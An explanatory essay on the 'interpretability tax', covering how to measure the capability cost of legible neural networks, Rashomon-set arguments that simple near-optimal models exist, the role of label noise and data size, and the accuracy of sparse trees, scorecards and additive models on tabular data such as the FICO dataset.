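# Does making a neural network interpretable have to cost capability?

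## What an interpretability tax is and how to measure one

An interpretability tax is the accuracy lost, or the extra training effort or running cost incurred, when developers build a neural network whose workings a person can follow instead of training one in the ordinary way. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the broader term, alignment tax, as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance involved in building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. That tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning the system removes all of its performance.

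Estimates of the interpretability tax differ by orders of magnitude. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models with most of their connections removed need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, fixed penalty for models that predict through a layer of human-named concepts. These results are compatible because the two teams use "interpretable" for different kinds of model and measure the tax in different units.

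### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a calculation made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by its own weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an ordinary network, or dense model, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so almost every neuron affects almost every neuron in the next layer.

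Training sets a neural network's weights automatically. It starts from random values and runs the network on batches of examples. After each batch, an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, called the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers therefore design the training process but don't choose what the network learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. People have to interpret the trained network to find out what it learned.

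A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss over a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At a loss of 2.8, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 6%, and an increase of 0.02 in the loss lowers that mean by 2% of its value. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e to the power L. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent and describes training as building a compressor of text, which is the same thing as a predictor of it.

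Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with attention layers that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, roughly six per weight for every training token, plus a term for attention.

### Four questions

"Does interpretability cost capability?" bundles together four questions, and people often offer evidence on one of them as if it settled another.

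1. Does a legible model exist among the near-optimal ones? The Rashomon set is the collection of all models in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. It may or may not contain one that a person can follow. The statistician Leo Breiman's "Occam dilemma", that simple predictors are seldom the most accurate, is a pessimistic answer.
2. Can training reach it? A set of weights can exist without any known procedure finding it.
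3. What does it cost to find and to run?
4. Would anyone recognise it as legible?

It helps to write the existence question down. Let F be all the networks of a given size, let S(f) be a score for how hard network f is to follow (the size of its circuits, say), and let k be the highest score that still counts as legible. The smallest possible tax is then

T(k) = min { L(f) : f in F, S(f) ≤ k } − min { L(f) : f in F }

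T(k) can't be negative, because the legible networks are a subset of all the networks. In practice, though, the tax can be negative, because ordinary training stops somewhere above the true minimum and a constraint might lead it to a better solution. The forum post *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that a constraint hurts only where it hinders the network in finding the real structure of its data, and that a constraint matching that structure would narrow the search and could improve the model. This is speculation, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

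In the formula, a tax is unavoidable if T(k) is above zero, meaning that no method removes it. An experiment with one method can only bound T(k) from above, because it shows that a network can reach this level of legibility with a given increase in loss, but another method might need a smaller increase. A hundred failed methods would make an unavoidable tax more plausible without proving one. A proof needs a lower bound, which is an argument that every network with a score under k has a loss higher by at least some positive amount. The most promising place to look for one is the theory of superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons.

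Equally good models can differ a lot in how easy they are to interpret, so whether training can reach a legible one is a separate question. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares language models that researchers deliberately trained to have some quirk. The experimenters matched the models on how strongly they showed the quirk, yet interpretability tools did far better on some than on others, depending on the training objective and how the experimenters generated the training data. Hardly any objective was reliably best, since the ranking changed from one quirk to the next. The choice of training method therefore affects how legible a network is even when behaviour is matched, but this experiment doesn't show how to choose a method that makes networks more legible.

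Recognition gets the least attention of the four questions, and it can undo an apparently good answer to the other three. *Interpretability isn't free*, an early post to use the term "interpretability tax", quotes a warning about SoLU, an activation function designed to give each neuron a single meaning. SoLU made some features line up with neurons, but the researchers suspected that many other features, essential to the loss, had become harder to find than in a regular model. Someone who looked only at the interpretable neurons would then believe they understood everything. High scores on automated interpretability tests are also weak evidence that anyone has understood a model's computation. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an existing network's activations as a few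 active features out of many. Autoencoders trained on untrained transformers with random weights scored nearly as well on these tests as those trained on real models.

### What experimenters mean by "legible"

Four senses of the word cover most of the experiments.

- A model can be short enough to read. In the strictest version, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability, a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The usual measure is a count, such as the number of terms in a formula or of leaves in a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests). The type of model doesn't settle the matter: Lipton notes that a deep tree, or a linear model with a great many inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.
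- Its neurons can each have one meaning. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated ones. To test this, a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a neuron, describes what they have in common, and checks the description on new inputs.
- It can have small circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that suffices for one behaviour. Gao and colleagues set 20 simple tasks in Python code, cut away as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on each task at 0.15, and counted the connections that remained.
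- Its predictions can pass through named concepts. In a concept bottleneck, the network first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have labelled, and then computes its output from those scores.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. The explanation for each weight must pass two complementary checks. A large fraction of weights pass in networks with few connections, but not in dense models.

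A result on one of these measures may not hold for another. A network with ten million neurons can be too large to read even if every neuron is monosemantic. A tiny circuit can still contain neurons that each serve several functions. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in their circuits were not monosemantic, particularly on the more complex tasks, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". A concept bottleneck makes the last step of the calculation readable, but in the language models of Madsen and colleagues, a full transformer computes the concept scores, and the bottleneck doesn't make that transformer any easier to interpret.

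Two measures of interpretability can rank the same pair of models differently. Mack and colleagues compared features built into their network with features that two kinds of sparse autoencoder had extracted from an ordinary one. The built-in features scored highest on sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features can detect a known concept (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769). They scored lowest on automated interpretability, where a language model tries to describe each feature (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891). Measures can also conflict within a single design. Madsen and colleagues tracked four of them and found that, at a fixed training budget, larger models separated concepts better, while models trained on more text had concept directions that better matched their labels. No single way of dividing the budget between model size and training text was best on all four measures.

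### Ways to state the cost

The most direct way to measure an interpretability tax is to train an interpretable model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same compute, then compare their loss or accuracy. The gap depends on how interpretable the model is made, so any single figure reflects a choice of level, even if that choice isn't stated. Gao and colleagues, for example, plot loss against circuit size and find that removing more connections from a network of fixed size shrinks the circuits but raises the loss.

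Alternatively, the tax can be measured as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute the legible model needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary one. Mack and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter network on 20 billion tokens, and an ordinary network of the same shape reached about the same loss after 3 billion, a factor of 6.7. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process in the fastest version of their design. Multiplying the two factors gives about 8, the low end of the 8 to 14 times that they estimate at this size. It is useful to keep the factors separate because better engineering could cut the time per token, but a developer who is short of training text would care mostly about the 6.7.

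Running a model takes compute every time somebody uses it, so a popular model can use more compute in running than in training. The factor of 100 to 1,000 for networks with few connections applies to running as well as training. In the concept models of Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, the added layer's share of all parameters shrinks as the rest of the network grows, because the list of concepts stays the same length. The share is about 89% when the rest of the network has 10 million parameters and about 4% when it has 8 billion.

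Search time matters most for small models on tabular data, where running the finished model takes little compute compared with finding it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse decision trees, produced much sparser trees than the standard method but took up to a hundred times as long.

It is hard to measure an interpretability tax by comparing models that differ in many ways. Steerling-8B, the largest model that Madsen and colleagues trained, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that had used 2 to 16 times more compute. But those models also differed in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. Their pairs of smaller models, which differ only in the concept layer, are better evidence.

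### From a gap in loss to a gap in compute

Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, which makes it possible to convert one statement of the tax into another. Suppose that an ordinary model trained with compute C reaches

L(C) = L_inf + b·C^(−a)

L_inf is the floor that no amount of training gets below, and b·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. Suppose the legible model trained with the same C is worse by d. To find the compute multiplier, look for the smaller budget C′ at which an ordinary model would have done equally badly:

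b·C′^(−a) = b·C^(−a) + d

Dividing both sides by b·C^(−a) and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

C/C′ = (1 + d / (b·C^(−a)))^(1/a)

If a = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the multiplier is 1.02 to the tenth power, or 1.22, when the reducible loss is 1.0, and 1.04 to the tenth power, or 1.48, when the reducible loss has fallen to 0.5. With this exponent, each halving of the reducible loss takes about a thousand times more compute.

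| Reducible loss | Compute, relative to the first row | Compute multiplier for a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | about a thousand | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | about a million | 2.16 |
| 0.125 | about a billion | 4.41 |

A constant gap in loss therefore means a growing gap in compute. Once an ordinary model's reducible loss falls to 0.02, no amount of compute will let a legible model with this gap match it. Conversely, if legible models always need ten times the compute, the gap in loss shrinks as models improve, from 0.26 at a reducible loss of 1.0 to 0.13 at 0.5. On a chart of losses, the two kinds of model will converge even though the tax in compute hasn't changed.

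A claim that the interpretability tax is "fixed" means little without a unit. Madsen and colleagues describe the tax from their concept layer in one place as at most a fixed offset in validation loss, and in another as a fixed shift in the scaling exponents. Making up for a fixed offset in loss takes increasing amounts of extra compute as models scale. The effect of a shift in an exponent compounds with scale, and the direction of the shift determines whether it helps or hurts.

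The conversion is also sensitive to numbers that researchers know only roughly. Halving the exponent a squares the multiplier. Uncertainty about the loss floor, L_inf, is a bigger problem. Madsen and colleagues estimate L_inf at 1.857 for their ordinary next-token models, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. For a model with a loss of 2.4 and a = 0.1, a gap of 0.02 would mean a multiplier anywhere from 1.25 to 1.51 across that interval.

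Small mismatches in loss matter for the same reason. Mack and colleagues matched their models' losses to within 1%, which allows a difference of 0.028 at a loss of 2.8. In the larger pair, the legible model's loss was 0.020 lower, so the reported factor of 6.7 is probably somewhat too high. In the smaller pair, its loss was 0.023 higher, so the reported factor of 9.4 is probably too low.

One way to judge the size of a 0.02-nat gap in loss is to convert it into months of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year since February 2026. A gap of 0.02 therefore equals about eleven months of progress at the earlier pace and about seven weeks at the recent one. However, OpenAI measured those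 losses on its own code, and a difference in nats on one body of text isn't equivalent to the same difference on another.

Loss is also only a proxy for capability. It describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A legible model with the same loss as an ordinary one might gain more or less from reinforcement learning, and a tax measured in nats would not include that difference.

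## The argument that many good models include a simple one

One optimistic answer to the existence question is that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, it would be odd if all of them were complicated. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, supplied the premise that many such models exist, but concluded that simplicity and accuracy conflict, which is the Occam dilemma. He named "the multiplicity of good models" Rashomon, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

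Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that a problem with a large Rashomon effect generally won't have an Occam dilemma. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models of his day were poor. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but those trees came from CART, his 1984 algorithm. CART chooses one split at a time by rule of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole, so it could miss a better tree of the same size. The other simple models he had in mind were linear, so a risk score, for example, had to rise or fall steadily with age.

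This explains how Breiman could have been wrong, but it doesn't show that good simple models exist. Rudin bases that claim on mathematics about sets of near-optimal models.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Take a class of models F, a dataset and a tolerance θ. Write L(f) for the loss of model f on the training data and f* for the model in F with the lowest loss. Then

Rashomon set: R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

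Rashomon ratio: size of R(F, θ) / size of F

Size is a count for a finite class and a volume for models with continuous weights. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) introduced the ratio as a measure of how easy a learning problem is. When the ratio is large, a good model is easy to find by chance.

A legible model belongs to the Rashomon set exactly when the smallest possible tax, T(k), is no more than θ. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise describes the trade-off as the situation where no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate ones. The claim that the Rashomon set contains a simple model is therefore stronger when θ is smaller. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. Semenova, Rudin and Parr used 5% in their classification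 experiments.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a different model. Two decision trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make identical predictions. To avoid counting such duplicates, Semenova, Rudin and Parr also define a pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions on the data instead of distinct models.

### Drawing a simple class at random

The easiest version of the argument uses a finite class. Suppose that F contains 100,000 models and that 1% of them, or 1,000, are near-optimal on new data. Now pick 526 models at random, without looking at the data, and call these the simple class. The probability that all 526 miss the near-optimal group is

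(99,000/100,000) · (98,999/99,999) · … · (98,475/99,475) ≈ 0.005

so the simple class contains at least one good model with a probability of 99.5%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give 99% for this case because they multiply by another 99.5%, the probability that the training data are not too misleading. The size of F hardly matters. What matters is the ratio: the simple class needs roughly 5.3 divided by the ratio, which comes to 104 models if 5% are good and 5,156 if only 0.1% are.

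Their theorem then compares the simple class with the best model in F. With 10,000 training examples, the lowest training error among the 526 simple models would be at most 2.5 percentage points below the true error of the best of all 100,000 models, and at most 1.6 points plus the tolerance above it. A developer could search only the simple class and expect to lose little accuracy.

Nobody picks a simple class this way, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial. They suggest that random sampling might still approximate how some simple classes are spread through complex ones. The approximation can also fail badly. Suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes", with all 1,024 combinations equally common. A tree that tests all ten inputs on every path can be perfect, and since each branch can test them in its own order, there are more than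 10^200 perfect trees of depth ten. A tree that tests at most nine inputs on any path is right exactly half the time. So all these good models compute the same function, and none of them is shallow. They are also a tiny share of all trees of that depth, which is a reason to look at the ratio instead of the count.

### When every good model has a simple neighbour

Semenova, Rudin and Parr's Theorem 9 is more realistic, replacing random sampling with a geometric argument based on a distance between models. For classifiers, a convenient distance is the share of inputs on which two models disagree. The theorem rests on two assumptions.

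- The loss is Lipschitz, which means that it can't change abruptly: if two models are a distance d apart, their losses differ by at most K·d for some constant K. With the disagreement distance, the average error rate has K = 1, because changing the answers to 3% of inputs can't add more than three points of error.
- The simple class covers the Rashomon set: for every model in the set, there is a simple model within a distance δ.

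The argument runs as follows.

1. Choose as many models from the Rashomon set as possible so that every two of them are more than 2δ apart. The number chosen, B, is the set's packing number.
2. By the covering assumption, each chosen model has a simple neighbour within δ.
3. These neighbours are all different. If one simple model were within δ of two chosen models, those two would be within 2δ of each other, which step 1 rules out. So there are at least B simple models.
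4. By the Lipschitz assumption, each simple neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher than that of the model it is close to, and so at most θ + Kδ above the best.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr state a slightly stronger conclusion, that the B simple models lie in the original Rashomon set, within θ of the best. Their proof ends at step 3 and doesn't establish this, but the gap is easy to close by starting from models within θ − Kδ of the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the packing as balls of models in the Rashomon set. If each ball lies wholly inside the set, so does the simple model in it. These repairs only work when δ is small compared with the tolerance. With K = 1 and θ = 0.05, the simple models are within six points of the best if δ is 0.01, but only within 25 points if δ is 0.2, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

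The argument depends almost entirely on the covering assumption. Steps 2 and 4, applied to the single best model, show that it has a simple neighbour at most Kδ worse. This would be true even if the Rashomon set contained only one model. A larger set increases the number of simple models that the theorem guarantees, but the best of them is still only guaranteed to be within Kδ of the best model.

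Having many good models does help if only some of them have simple neighbours. If each of 526 well-separated good models had an independent 1% chance of having a simple neighbour, the probability that at least one did would be 99.5%, by the same arithmetic as in the random draw. But those chances need not be independent, and in the odd-or-even example they are all zero. The intuition that one of so many good models must be simple therefore depends on an assumption about how simple models are distributed among good ones.

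Each assumption fails in its own way.

- **No cover.** The simple models can all be bunched in a part of the class where the loss is high. In the odd-or-even task, every tree of depth nine or less disagrees with the correct answer on half of the inputs. The smallest possible δ is therefore 0.5, and step 4 allows for 50 points of extra error.
- **No Lipschitz constant.** A simple model can be very close to a good one and still have a much higher loss. Suppose one language model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001. The probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but the losses on that token are 6.9 and 13.8 nats. A distance measured in log-probabilities would avoid the problem, though it would also make a close simple neighbour harder to find.

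Rudin and colleagues argue that the covering assumption is reasonable for tabular data because sparse decision trees cover deeper ones and trees in general can approximate any function. They also cite a theorem that any boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, is equivalent to a single tree. But that single tree is deeper than the small ones, and approximating a function may take more leaves than a person can read.

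Approximation theory gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a result for functions made of N constant pieces on a fixed partition, with d inputs. The error is at most a constant times N^(−1/d), so halving this bound takes 4 times as many pieces with two inputs and about a million times as many with 20. In practice a short tree might do far better, because a tree can choose its own pieces and real data may depend on only a few of the inputs. Whether it does depends on the data, so the only way to find out is to test it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets that people use.

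### The Rashomon curve

They looked at 52 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used for benchmarking. Of these, 38 were for classification and 14 were for predicting a number. For each classification dataset, they used decision trees of depths one to seven. At each depth they recorded the lowest training error and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. For the other 14 datasets, they used polynomials of degrees one to eight.

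The logarithm of the ratio, plotted against the error, forms a Rashomon curve, shaped like the Greek letter Γ. As the trees get deeper, the error falls at first while the ratio stays about level or rises. Then the error stops falling and the ratio drops sharply. All 52 datasets showed all or part of this shape. On very easy datasets, where a tree with one question already fits well, only the drop in the ratio is visible. The corner, called the Rashomon elbow, marks the smallest class that still fits the data well. Models from that class tended to do at least as well on new data as models from larger classes.

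The ratio collapses partly because the total number of trees grows so quickly with depth. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 80 trees of depth one and about 10^204 of depth seven. The number of good trees also grows, but more slowly. The informative part of the curve is where the error stops falling, which is evidence that the extra depth was unnecessary. A developer could see that without estimating the ratio.

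The more relevant experiment compared five standard algorithms on the 38 classification datasets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr treated logistic regression and CART as simple, and the other three, such as random forests, as more complex. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and all of them did about as well on new data. The algorithms also had similar accuracies on some datasets with small ratios, so similar accuracies don't guarantee a large ratio. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several very different algorithms as an easy check. If their scores are similar, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth putting effort into finding a simple model.

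Two details make this weaker than it sounds. First, many developers would pay a good deal to close a gap of five points of accuracy. Second, the ratios that count as "large" here are around 10^−37 percent, or one model in 10^39. There are about 3 × 10^11 trees of depth three on 20 yes-or-no inputs. If those were a random sample from a space with one good model in 10^39, the expected number of good ones among them would be about 3 × 10^−28. Simple models still did well on these datasets, which random sampling can't explain, so good models must be far more common among simple trees than in the space as a whole. Semenova, Rudin and Parr rightly note that a poorly chosen model class can make the ratio look artificially small, but this also means that the ratio's absolute value is little help in judging whether a simple model exists.

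### How noise makes room for simple models

The success of simple models may depend on the data. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that the key property is noise in the labels, which they link to simple models through a four-step causal chain. Labels are noisy when the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two people with identical records can differ in whether they fall ill next year.

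**Noise makes the measured loss more variable.** A model that is wrong with probability e has a loss of 1 or 0 on each example, with variance e(1 − e). If noise flips each label with probability ρ, the error rate becomes

e′ = e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

For e = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20 this is 0.26, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

**Higher variance makes overfitting worse.** Semenova, Chen and colleagues bound the gap between a good model's error on new data and its error on n training examples by

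2c/(3n) + √(2σ²c/n)

where σ² is the largest variance among the near-optimal models and c grows with the logarithm of their number. Take n = 1,000 and c = 10, which corresponds to about 220 good models and a 1% chance that the bound fails. If σ² goes from 0.09 to 0.19, the bound goes from 4.9 points to about 6.9.

**The analyst chooses a smaller class.** An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the overfitting and restrict the class, for example by limiting tree depth. In a simulation with CART on four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as the researchers added noise.

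**Smaller model classes have larger Rashomon ratios.** Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove this for trees under assumptions about how cleanly the leaves of good trees separate the labels and how many inputs are useless. They also computed ratios on 19 datasets for trees or linear models of increasing size, and the ratios fell as the models grew. They argue that when a larger share of the models in a class are good, an even simpler good model is likely to exist.

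The final inference relies on the earlier assumption about scattering. The argument depends as much on limited data as on noise. With 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, the noisy bound in the second step drops from 6.9 points to about 0.6, so the analyst has much less reason to choose a smaller class.

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set more directly, regardless of what the analyst does. According to the formula for e′, random flips multiply every difference in error between two models by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 5% of clean labels and a simple one on 13%. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, their expected error rates become 27.5% and 31.5%. The gap shrinks from eight points to four, so a tolerance of five points now admits the simple model, even though it is no better at the underlying task. The smaller gap is the real difference in predictive performance for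 a lender or a hospital that can only ever observe noisy outcomes, but it understates the accuracy lost by choosing the simple model for someone whose training labels are noisy but who cares about the clean answer.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested how noise affects the Rashomon set by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listing all the near-optimal sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of these trees increased with noise. The average disagreement between their predictions also tended to increase, except on two datasets where it stayed about the same. They also proved that adding noise to the inputs increases the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They say that the evidence for a general link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Their classification results also use a loss that counts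 mistakes, and it isn't clear how to extend them to losses that depend on how wrong a prediction is.

Rudin's current version of the claim has two conditions: there must be enough noise to produce a Rashomon effect, and the simple class must be able to represent the complex one well enough. She applies it to problems such as predicting loan defaults or reoffending, but not to computer vision or language, which she classes as non-noisy. The second condition is the covering assumption again, and noise does not guarantee it.

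### When a constraint costs accuracy and when it adds some

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) make no assumption about how many good models there are. They also leave interpretability undefined, supposing only that someone has judged each model in a class to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. They then ask what happens when learning is restricted to the interpretable models.

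A trained model's error on new data is the sum of two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the learner has only a finite sample and picks a model that is somewhat worse than the best. Restricting the class can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, for the same reason that T(k) can't be negative. But a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit, so the restriction often lowers the estimation error. The net cost is

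(rise in approximation error) − (fall in estimation error)

and it can have either sign.

Dziugaite and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the best model in the unrestricted class has an error of 10% and the best legible model has 12%. Standard bounds on estimation error shrink roughly as √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the class, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. Suppose also that C is 9 for the unrestricted class and 1 for the legible class, and that the actual estimation error equals the bound.

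| Training examples | Unrestricted class | Legible class | Net cost of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 9.5 = 19.5% | 12 + 3.2 = 15.2% | −4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 10 + 3.0 = 13.0% | 12 + 1.0 = 13.0% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 + 0.3 = 10.3% | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1% | +1.8 points |

Only the amount of data differs between the rows, and as it grows, the legible class goes from clearly better to clearly worse. Two research groups could therefore report opposite effects of interpretability on accuracy and both be right. With more data, the net loss in accuracy approaches the two-point gap in approximation error. It would approach zero only if the legible class contained a model as good as the best unrestricted one.

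The measured tax can be negative because ordinary training stops short of the minimum, and also because the constraint can prevent overfitting. The benefit from preventing overfitting is largest when data are scarce relative to the capacity of the unrestricted class.

Low noise can remove this benefit. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink much faster, as C/m. If the unrestricted class in the first row could reach an error near zero, its estimation error would be about 0.9 points instead of 9.5. If the best legible model still had an error of 12%, the legible class would keep its slower rate and its estimation error of 3.2 points, so both parts of the sum would be larger for the legible class. This fits Rudin's division between noisy and non-noisy problems, but the argument doesn't require counting good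 models.

Finally, a legible model can exist that is as accurate as any other and still be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from learning theory, a rule of the form "A or B or C" in which each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. A person could read such a rule easily. But even when one fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find a low-error rule of this form in reasonable time as the number of inputs grows, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The same rule can be rewritten as one long list of "this or that or the other" conditions, and there is a fast algorithm for learning lists of that kind. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, though, there are 64,000 possible conditions, and the list the algorithm returns may be far too long to follow. The algorithm also needs more training examples than a search for the short rule would.

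The search is often manageable for small decision trees. Rudin and colleagues describe an algorithm, TreeFARMS, that can list every near-optimal sparse tree for a dataset within minutes for most problems of reasonable size. A user can then pick the tree that makes the most sense to them.

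## Accuracy of interpretable models on tables of data

Sparse trees are one of several kinds of interpretable model for tabular data, such as a table with one row per loan applicant and one column per fact about them. In the best-known case studies, these models are as accurate as black boxes, which are models too complicated for a person to follow, but on broad benchmarks they are modestly less accurate. Across 51 datasets, a leading additive model has 4% to 5% more error than the best boosted trees and about 12% more than a leading neural network pretrained for tables.

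### How the legible models work

Each path through a decision tree ends in a prediction, called a leaf. An optimised sparse tree is one that minimises

(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ · (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of the training examples. The GOSDT algorithm finds the best tree by ruling out whole families of trees when it can prove that none of them beats the best tree found so far.

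CART can miss the best tree because it chooses one question at a time. Suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true, and that all four combinations are equally common. Asking about only one of them doesn't help predict default, because half the borrowers default whatever the answer. CART may therefore start with a third question that happens to match the outcome slightly better than chance. The optimal tree tests A and then B, and its four leaves classify every borrower correctly.

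A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. A made-up one for loans might be:

- missed a payment in the past year: 3 points
- uses more than 80% of available credit: 2 points
- oldest account is over ten years old: −2 points

If the risk is 1/(1 + e^(2 − points)), an applicant with no points has a 12% risk of default, and one with only a missed payment, worth 3 points, has a 73% risk. Choosing the whole numbers is hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression can make it much less accurate. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they could change the score by 1.2. Algorithms such as FasterRisk search directly for good whole-number scorecards. Rudin says that well-optimised scorecards are as accurate as black-box models in many applications.

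An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each single-variable term is a curve that a person can read on a chart. In a model of reoffending, for example, the curve for age can fall and then level off, which a straight line can't do. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as a heat map. A large loan might be risky only for people with low incomes, but separate curves for loan size and income would add the same risk for a large loan at every income. A pair term lets the added risk depend on income. A model with only these two kinds of terms still can't represent an effect that depends on three variables at once.

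The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model built in almost the same way as boosted trees. Boosted tree programs, such as LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost, fit a small tree to the remaining errors, add a fraction of its output to the prediction, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Each tree can mix several variables, so nobody can draw the total as a set of charts. An EBM allows each tree only one variable and takes the variables in turn, so all the trees that use age, for example, add up to one curve. It then does the same for selected pairs of variables. Comparing an EBM with boosted trees therefore comes close to isolating the additive constraint's effect on accuracy.

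Neural networks pretrained for tables are newer competitors. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a guide to benchmarks, describes one, TabPFN v2, as a transformer trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets. The user supplies the whole training table along with the new rows, and the network outputs its predictions in a single pass without changing any weights. It produces no fitted rules or curves to inspect, and a prediction can depend on any weight in the network and any row in the table.

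### Credit, recidivism and manholes

FICO, a US credit scoring company, released a dataset with 23 variables for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. The task was to predict who would default on a loan. The results below suggest that a model can be both interpretable and accurate on these data, which, according to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought impossible. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

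| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse tree with 7 leaves | about 72% | not given |
| Sparse additive model, no pairs | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

GOSDT found the tree in 8.1 seconds, and another algorithm found the sparse additive model in 3.15 seconds. Most of these accuracies vary by about two points across test folds, so one-point differences in the table mean little.

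Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, did as well on the FICO data as boosted trees and a deep network, so the data hold little that only a complex model could use. FICO is a good counterexample to the claim that accuracy always requires a black box, but it isn't evidence of how well interpretable models do on problems where complexity helps.

Rudin and colleagues note that the sample looks like an unusually difficult group of high-risk borrowers, and take this as a sign that interpretable models could succeed on a much broader range of problems. It seems at least as reasonable to infer that their success may not extend to other problems, because noise shrinks the gaps in accuracy between models and makes it easier for simple models to match complex ones.

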